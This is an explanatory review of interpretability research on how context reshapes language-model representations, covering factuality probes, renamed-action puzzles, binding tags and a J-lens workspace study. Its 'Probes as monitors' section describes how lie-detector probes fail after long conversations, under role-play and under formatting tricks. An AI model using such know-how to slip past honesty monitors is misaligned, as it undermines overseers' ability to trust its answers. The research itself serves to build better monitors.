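To separate them, the researchers retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day script, and always labelled the questions by the real facts. The new probe therefore had to rely on something that stayed the same when the model's answers flipped.

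### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then applied the retrained probe to two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers put both in its prompt as though it had.

The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed similarly.

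| Questions | No earlier context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's own identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are better evidence than the consciousness results, because people disagree about the correct answers to questions about machine consciousness. The margin flipped in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal was not a side effect of using someone else's script. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also reversed, though less strongly, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

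Stories that the model wrote at the user's request had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about its subject. One about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

The researchers also steered Gemma with a direction found at the token just before the answer. With no earlier context, this pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation it pushed the model towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. Because of this difference, testing an intervention in one long conversation doesn't establish that it is safe in another. The experiment doesn't show that the reversed margins cause Gemma's answers, because the margins were measured at a later token and along a different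 direction.

### A change of belief or a change of role

The conversation may change what the model represents as true, or the probe may measure what the model's current role would say or accept. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second interpretation. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, in which the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. A change in what the model represents as true would presumably not reverse with every message.

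At the end of the chakras conversation, they also added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This exchange gave the model a new role but no new evidence about chakras. The margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive.

Their other results fit both interpretations. A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so the stable general facts fit role-play. They also fit a change of belief limited to chakras. Fiction should have little effect in either case, since a story isn't evidence about the world.

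The opposite-day training doesn't rule out role-play either. Someone playing opposite day says that the Earth is larger than the sun, but still believes that the sun is larger. A probe for what the current character believes would therefore pass the opposite-day test, and its output would reverse when the character came to believe in chakras.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such changes when models played historical figures. They wrote false statements that a figure like Darwin would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per figure raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged on the statements, the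 model defended them 14% of the time. Prompts that described the figure also changed what the model said much more than they changed the probe scores.

Other kinds of training changed the truth-probe scores more. A more intensive method for teaching a character raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the statements 62% of the time. Training on harmful medical advice made the model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This training also raised scores by 0.28 for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities. A model can thus play a role with little change in its truth-probe scores, though some training changes both its behavior and the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

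This makes Gemma's complete reversal harder to explain as ordinary role-play. One difference is that the model itself makes claims about the topic in the chakras script, whereas a prompt can set up Darwin's character without mentioning the aether. A good test would be to replay a long conversation in which "Darwin" defends the aether and then score the same statements.

A third possibility is that the model represents the truth first and then converts it into the answer its role requires. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found this sequence in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated one factuality direction from prompts asking for honest answers and another from prompts asking for lies. In the early layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. The directions then rotated apart until they were almost opposite in the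 later layers. The same thing happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it described left and right from another person's position, which involves no deception.

While the model answered honestly, the researchers then replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the middle layers with those heads' average outputs during lies. This shifted the model's answers towards lying and made the direction rotate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lies have a common cause, rather than one causing the other. Their account may not extend to the chakras conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in essentially every layer where their probe could detect factuality. They found no earlier layer without the reversal.

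### Puzzles with renamed actions

The second study, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), examines QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model solved 96% of simple puzzles about rearranging four blocks with the actions "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack". With these actions renamed "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and the facts about the blocks also renamed, it solved about a third.

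The researchers added 14 more sets of names to the original. The model solved 5% of puzzles that used gardening terms such as "plant" and "prune", one of the hardest sets, and 48% of those that used "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". The usual meanings of words seem harder to set aside when the words already belong together. The model solved 65% with random letters, but only because it recognised the original puzzle, so the researchers left that set out of the analysis.

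To see whether "attack" came to represent picking up a block, they built a vector for each action:

1. At a given point in the reasoning, find recent occurrences of the action's name and average their activations over many puzzles.
2. Subtract the average of all four actions in that naming, which removes what they have in common.
3. Average the results for the same action across namings, which should cancel the ordinary meanings of the words.

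Suppose that after step 2, the vectors for "pick up" in three namings are (1, 0.9), (1, −0.7) and (1, −0.2). The first number records the action's role in the puzzle, and the second comes from the ordinary word. The first two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.23. The average of all three is (1, 0), which keeps only the role and has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the first vector.

In QwQ, vectors for the same action under different names became more similar as the reasoning went on, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. At about that point, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began trying to combine them into plans. A plausible explanation is that it had by then worked out most of what each action does. The levelling-off appeared whether the researchers compared vectors from the other namings with those from 4,000, 7,000 or 10,000 tokens into the first naming's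 reasoning, so it is probably not an artefact of the comparison.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that each action's vector became less similar to the averages for the other actions, and say the model was actively distinguishing the actions. But this drop in similarity is not independent evidence, because step 2 makes the four vectors in each naming add up to zero. An action's vector can therefore hardly become more similar to its own average without becoming less similar to the others.

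A comparison with ordinary puzzles, in which "pick up" keeps its usual name, was more informative. At first, the model's vector for "pick up" had almost no similarity to the average vector from the renamed puzzles, but the similarity grew as the model reasoned. Apparently, the model forms a representation of even a familiar phrase's role in the particular puzzle. The researchers call these developing representations Fluid Reasoning Representations.

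### Late vectors in early reasoning

If the later vectors contain a better understanding of the actions, giving them to the model earlier should help. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from correctly solved puzzles at about 7,000 tokens and mixed them into the activations for the matching action names between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of new attempts:

$$h'=\tfrac23\,h+\tfrac13\,v$$

They then rescaled the result to the original length of h. Accuracy rose from 33% to 43% for the "attack" naming, and to 44% with the average across namings.

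These results come from the best of four layers and the naming that responded most. The researchers tested eight combinations of layer and vector. Three produced statistically significant gains, averaging 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points across 14 namings, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that the refined vectors help, although a few namings may benefit much more.

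The control results were also mixed. Random vectors did not help at layer 20, as expected if the content of the refined vectors mattered. They did help in the earliest layers, perhaps by disrupting misleading word meanings. In a smaller exploratory test, the researchers gave each action another action's vector. This reduced accuracy in the middle layers. In some later layers, it increased accuracy about as much as the correct vectors did, so knowledge of what each action does can't explain that increase.

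Two other tests support the researchers' account. When they replaced the activations for the action names with vectors built from the cross-naming averages, the model did better if each action got its own vector than if the vectors were shuffled. Subtracting the refined vectors also lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. But the model still reached reasonable accuracy when the same vector replaced the activations for every action name, so it can't depend entirely on these codes in the part of the reasoning that the researchers altered.

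QwQ's reasoning training doesn't seem to produce the codes. When its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the reasoning that QwQ had written, the base model's vectors converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model solved none of the renamed puzzles by itself. Reasoning training may add the ability to write the long, useful context from which either model can build these codes. Converging vectors also don't prove that a model can solve the puzzle, because the base model was reading QwQ's reasoning.

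### What context does to a code

In Gemma, the conversation reverses the readings from a direction that was reliable in short prompts. In QwQ, the reasoning gives unrelated words a shared set of representations that depend less on the words' ordinary meanings. A dictionary of activations would fail differently in each case. For Gemma, an entry for "factual" would have the wrong sign when the topic is chakras but the right sign when it is the vacuum of space. For QwQ, an entry for "attack" would not capture the word's new use, but an entry for picking up a block would partly fit "attack", "whisper" and "plant".

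In QwQ, the code for the word changes during the reasoning while the code for the concept becomes more consistent across puzzles, so the model doesn't fit a simple contrast between fluid and stable codes. Gemma's answers may also keep a regular structure, since a clearly negative margin means that correct and incorrect answers are still far apart. A probe fitted within that conversation could probably separate them, but training it would require knowing the correct answers.

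### Probes as monitors

A developer might use a factuality probe to stop a conversation when the model's answers look false. A probe trained on short prompts could miss false answers about chakras and flag true ones. Checking the probe during the conversation with a few general questions would not reveal the problem, because its readings on those stay mostly correct. Methods that need no labels can also fail. Lampinen and colleagues tested one that looks for a direction giving consistent answers to yes-or-no questions, and after long conversations it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

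In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

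| Training material for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced false answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

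In the first test, true answers followed an assistant prompt and false answers followed a character prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. The second test removed this clue, and two of the probes in the table fell below chance. In the formatting test, the model had to answer in square brackets, but only the false answer followed this rule. For 7 + 6, for example, the true answer was "(13)" and the false answer was "[11]". The four older probes in the table nearly always scored the false answer higher, apparently because they had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

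The researchers trained their new probe partly on questions where the prompt required the false answer. The probe therefore had to distinguish true answers from answers that merely followed the prompt, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is more impressive. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in the chakras experiment, it scored at least 0.900 in both character tests.

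But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions after a character prompt. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on forced false answers, through opposite day, and its readings still reversed over a longer conversation. The two probes differ in their training questions and in the token they read, so von Klinski and colleagues' probe may be less likely to reverse. Running it on the chakras conversation would test this directly.

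Another option is to monitor how an activation changes from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these changes to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was 90% accurate, and 77% accurate when the instructions were worded in unfamiliar ways. Guessing would give 33%. When they trained it on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on roles that only gave the model a motive, such as a salesperson on commission, accuracy fell to 68%. The changes between layers are informative, but how well a classifier can interpret them also depends on the contexts in its training data.

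### Interpretability tools that account for time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the problem affects sparse autoencoders as well as probes. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token's activation separately, and its training loss for a text is the sum of the losses at each token. Shuffling the activations would not change that sum, so training does not reward the autoencoder for learning how one token's representation depends on earlier ones. In statistical terms, the method assumes that concepts at different points in the text are independent, and that the number of active concepts does not grow as the text goes on.

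Activations in real models violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that they varied in more dimensions later in a text, which suggests they contained more information. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current token's activation. Even 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would account for about 25%, but the real activations were also much more structured than artificial data that lacked this dependence on position.

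Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t=x_t^{\text{predictable}}+x_t^{\text{novel}}$$

One method uses an attention step to estimate the part of each activation that is predictable from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder to describe the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders. In stories, the predictable part was similar for words in the same event, even when the words had little in common, whereas ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped repeated words such as "and".

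The method also did better on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoder entries suggested the misleading one, in which "the old man" is a person.

A tool like this might help a monitor separate the role that a conversation has built up from the claim in the latest sentence, but Lubana and colleagues did not test it on reversed factuality readings. Both parts of the tool use the same fixed list of directions, so earlier text can change the mixture of directions but not the meaning assigned to each one. If the direction for "factual" reversed during a conversation, its label would still be wrong.

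## How models combine concepts within a context

"Ann has the key, Bob has the map" and "Ann has the map, Bob has the key" contain the same words, so a list of the concepts in each sentence would be identical. To answer a question about Ann, a model also has to represent which item is hers. This pairing exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training and must represent it in its activations as it processes the text.

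### Tags that link a name to an item

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how two early families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia, do this. A typical prompt said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which it adds to both the name and the country:

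$$\text{name}=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \text{country}=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here f<sub>E</sub>(e) and f<sub>A</sub>(a) are the codes for the name and the country, and k is the pair's place in the list. The tag has one vector for names and a matching vector for countries. To find Bob's country, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, where the first identifies the word and the second is a tag that links a person to an object with the same tag. "Ann" is (7, 1) and "key" is (3, 1), while "Bob" is (9, −1) and "map" is (5, −1), so Ann has the key and Bob has the map. Subtracting 2 from the key's tag and adding 2 to the map's swaps the two tags, which should make the model answer that Ann has the map.

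Feng and Steinhardt made this swap in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. To estimate the difference between two tags, they averaged the activations for the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their own codes roughly cancelled out. The table shows accuracy measured against the original prompt.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
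|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave each person the other's city. If the swap had only destroyed the record, the model would still have guessed right about half the time. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

In the earlier example, adding the vectors for "dogs" and "cats" lost who was chasing whom. Adding a tag avoids this problem because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If the four vectors in the invented example were added together, the total would be (24, 0) whichever person had the key, so the pairing would be lost. Smolensky's tensor products can store all the pairings in one grid, while these tags need the pairings to stay spread over several tokens.

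### How far the tags can be reused

When the researchers replaced a country's activation with a different country's activation from another prompt, the model assigned the new country to the person originally paired with the first one. The country's code and the tag can therefore vary separately. Different activations can contain the same code, as with "dog as agent" and "dog as patient".

The tags also work across tasks. The researchers took prompts with three people and three countries, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, and replaced the tags with ones estimated from other tasks.

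| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Prompts listing all the names before the countries | 87% |
| A task about fruit | 80% |
| Questions about coloured shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

Tags that pair colours with shapes can apparently also pair people with countries, which is good evidence for reusable structure. The reuse has limits, as seen in the biographies, whose attributes were several tokens long. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different binding mechanism.

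Tags fail when they are too similar. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the researchers gave the two pairs artificial tags and varied the distance between them. Accuracy was high for distant tags but fell to about 50%, or chance, for nearly identical ones. The accuracy figures above correct for the model's general tendency to favor countries mentioned later, regardless of whom they belonged to.

### Position, partner or pointer

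The tags depend on the order of the pairs, but the model doesn't find an answer by its location in the prompt. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position information of the two names and left their tags alone, the answers hardly changed. "Position" in this research therefore usually means a pair's place in the list, which the activations already encode.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) describes lookup by position as the prevailing view and proposes two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the word in the question and returns that word's partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

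In an ordinary prompt, all three give the same answer, but swapping activations can make their answers differ. Suppose the prompt says that Ann has the key, Bob the map, Cal the pen and Dee the cup, and asks about Dee. In a second prompt, Cal comes first and has the map, and the question is about Cal. A researcher takes the activation that the model uses to retrieve its answer in the second prompt and puts it into the first.

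| What the activation contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (first) | key |
| The word in the question (Cal) | pen |
| A pointer to the answer (map) | map |

If Cal had a lamp in the second prompt, the pointer would fail because the first prompt contains no lamp. This failure distinguishes a pointer from an already retrieved answer, which the model could output in any prompt.

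A pointer is useful when the answer appears in the text before the word used in the question. Suppose the text is "Ann has the key" and the question is "Who has the key?" The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Ann" can't contain anything about the key that comes later. But the activation at "key" can contain a pointer to Ann, which the model can follow back to her name.

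Having several mechanisms should matter more in longer lists. If neighbouring positions have similar tags, lookup by position should sometimes return a neighbour's item, while lexical lookup should fail mainly for people with similar names, wherever they appear. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps reversed almost every answer in lists of only two pairs. The tags they used were averages over many names, so a strong lexical mechanism would probably have preserved some of the original answers. This suggests that LLaMA relied mostly on position in these short lists, but it is weak evidence about long ones.

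### Rules that apply to new words

Some patterns depend only on which words are the same. In "cat pen cat, sun map sun, tea dog", the next word should be "tea". An ordinary induction head, which copies whatever followed a word last time, can't help because "dog" hasn't occurred before. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three kinds of attention head that solve such problems in Llama3-70B, a model Meta released in 2024. Applied to this example, they would work as follows:

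1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace words with variables based on how the words are related. The last word of "cat pen cat" matches the first, so both get the variable A, and "pen" gets B. "Sun map sun" also becomes A B A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. The current group has A and B so far, so the next variable is A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which word is A in the current group and output "tea".

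With "cat pen pen, sun map map", the model would predict the variable B, the second word in each group, and answer "dog". To test whether the middle layers use variables, researchers can swap in an activation from a prompt with entirely different words. If the activation carries B, the model should answer "dog" here. If it carries a particular word instead, the model should output a word from the other prompt.

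A variable that can stand for any word is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematic behaviour required, so Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that their findings may help resolve the debate between symbolic and neural approaches. But these rules are about whether words are the same, and a model could use variables for them and still handle other rules, such as those about family relations, in a different way.

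In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), transformers trained from scratch on such a task also developed symbol abstraction heads. These heads inferred the rule from the example, and a rotation mechanism applied it to the new words. Symbol abstraction, the first stage, therefore does not require large-scale training on ordinary language. But the small networks reproduced only some of the features found in large models, so they may apply the rule differently.

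### Concepts that a model is ready to say

A model may need to use an item it has found in a further step. For example, to answer where Bob lives, it must find Thailand and then its capital. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have a shared set of representations for such intermediate results.

The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people have no access to the circuits that adjust their posture, but they can describe and use an image that comes to mind. The researchers studied only this kind of access and took no position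 on whether models have subjective experience.

They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a grid of numbers, called a Jacobian, that measures how a tiny change in the activation at token t affects the final activation at the same or a later token t′. The researchers averaged these grids over token positions and 1,000 texts, then combined the average with the model's output vectors to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

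The J-lens averages each direction's effect across texts, so it can miss a direction whose effect reverses from one text to another. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one text and 0.4 in another. The average effect is 0.5, so this direction contributes to the lens. If a second direction raises the score by 0.8 in one text and lowers it by 0.8 in the other, its average effect is zero and it contributes nothing. Because of this averaging, the J-lens is a fixed dictionary for each layer. It can show that some concepts have stable codes, but it could miss a code that reverses with the context, as Gemma's factuality readings did.

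The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It typically accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

### Changing an unspoken step

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readings, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

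The model probably finds the animal first, because swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" directly. If these swaps had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", they should have taken effect at the same depth as swapping "8".

The model can also put concepts into the J-space on request. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readings showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the copied text.

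In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped in either the J-space part of another item's representation or the rest of it. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of a typical concept's variation, but swapping it moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A part's share of the variation can therefore be a poor guide to its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues found in small networks.

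To test reuse, the researchers replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to fit China. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 such swaps produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use directions that don't match the number words. In either case, one direction per word doesn't cover every use of a concept.

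### What the model does without the J-space

A passage in Spanish gave the clearest contrast. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings for all these tasks, so its presence didn't mean that the model was using it.

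Information about line length entered the J-space only when the model was asked about it. While the model continued a text with a fixed line width, no character counts appeared in the readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its character count along a curve, and Sonnet 4.5 may do something similar. If so, Sonnet 4.5 can hold one quantity in two formats, a curve for breaking lines and a word for answering questions.

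The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before, but it became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its arithmetic suffered less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

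### Whether this is a workspace

Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the paper. In it, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, called the finding a landmark but listed several differences between brains and language models. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Information also enters the brain's workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way. People can usually hold only three or four items in working memory, compared with about 25 active J-lens directions in the model.

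In further experiments, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, activations mostly settled on one country or the other. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readings at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 directions therefore seem to describe the same few ideas.

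Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they distinguish this from having a single workspace. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might be available through separate routes and have little influence on each other. They also note that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so the directions' effect on many parts of the network is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Anthropic found attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content between tokens, but Butlin et al. consider this inconclusive.

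Neel Nanda reports replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but declines to judge the comparison with a global workspace. In some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer, so the two steps may be less clearly separated in that model.

### Concepts without their relations

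The J-lens gives a list of words, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that this leaves out how the concepts are bound together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of which describes which. After either sentence about Ann and Bob, the lens might list "Ann", "Bob", "key" and "map". It has directions only for tokens in the vocabulary, which doesn't include binding tags. The lens would also miss separate representations for a dog as the one acting and as the one acted upon, a similar example from Butlin and his co-authors.

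Binding tags and abstract variables are better candidates for structure that a model assembles from the context, because it can apply them to pairings and words it hasn't encountered in that arrangement. So far the direct evidence comes mostly from short lists and simple patterns. A model also can't always use the structure it builds. Lepori and colleagues' models, for example, formed a grid of words but often failed to apply a rule that required it.

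Researchers could test whether tags and the J-space work together by repeating Feng and Steinhardt's swap in a newer model. To say which city Alice lives in, the model has to use her tag to find France and then recall its capital. If the country passes through the J-space, swapping the tags should change "France" to "Thailand" in the J-lens readings and, in later layers, the answer from Paris to Bangkok.
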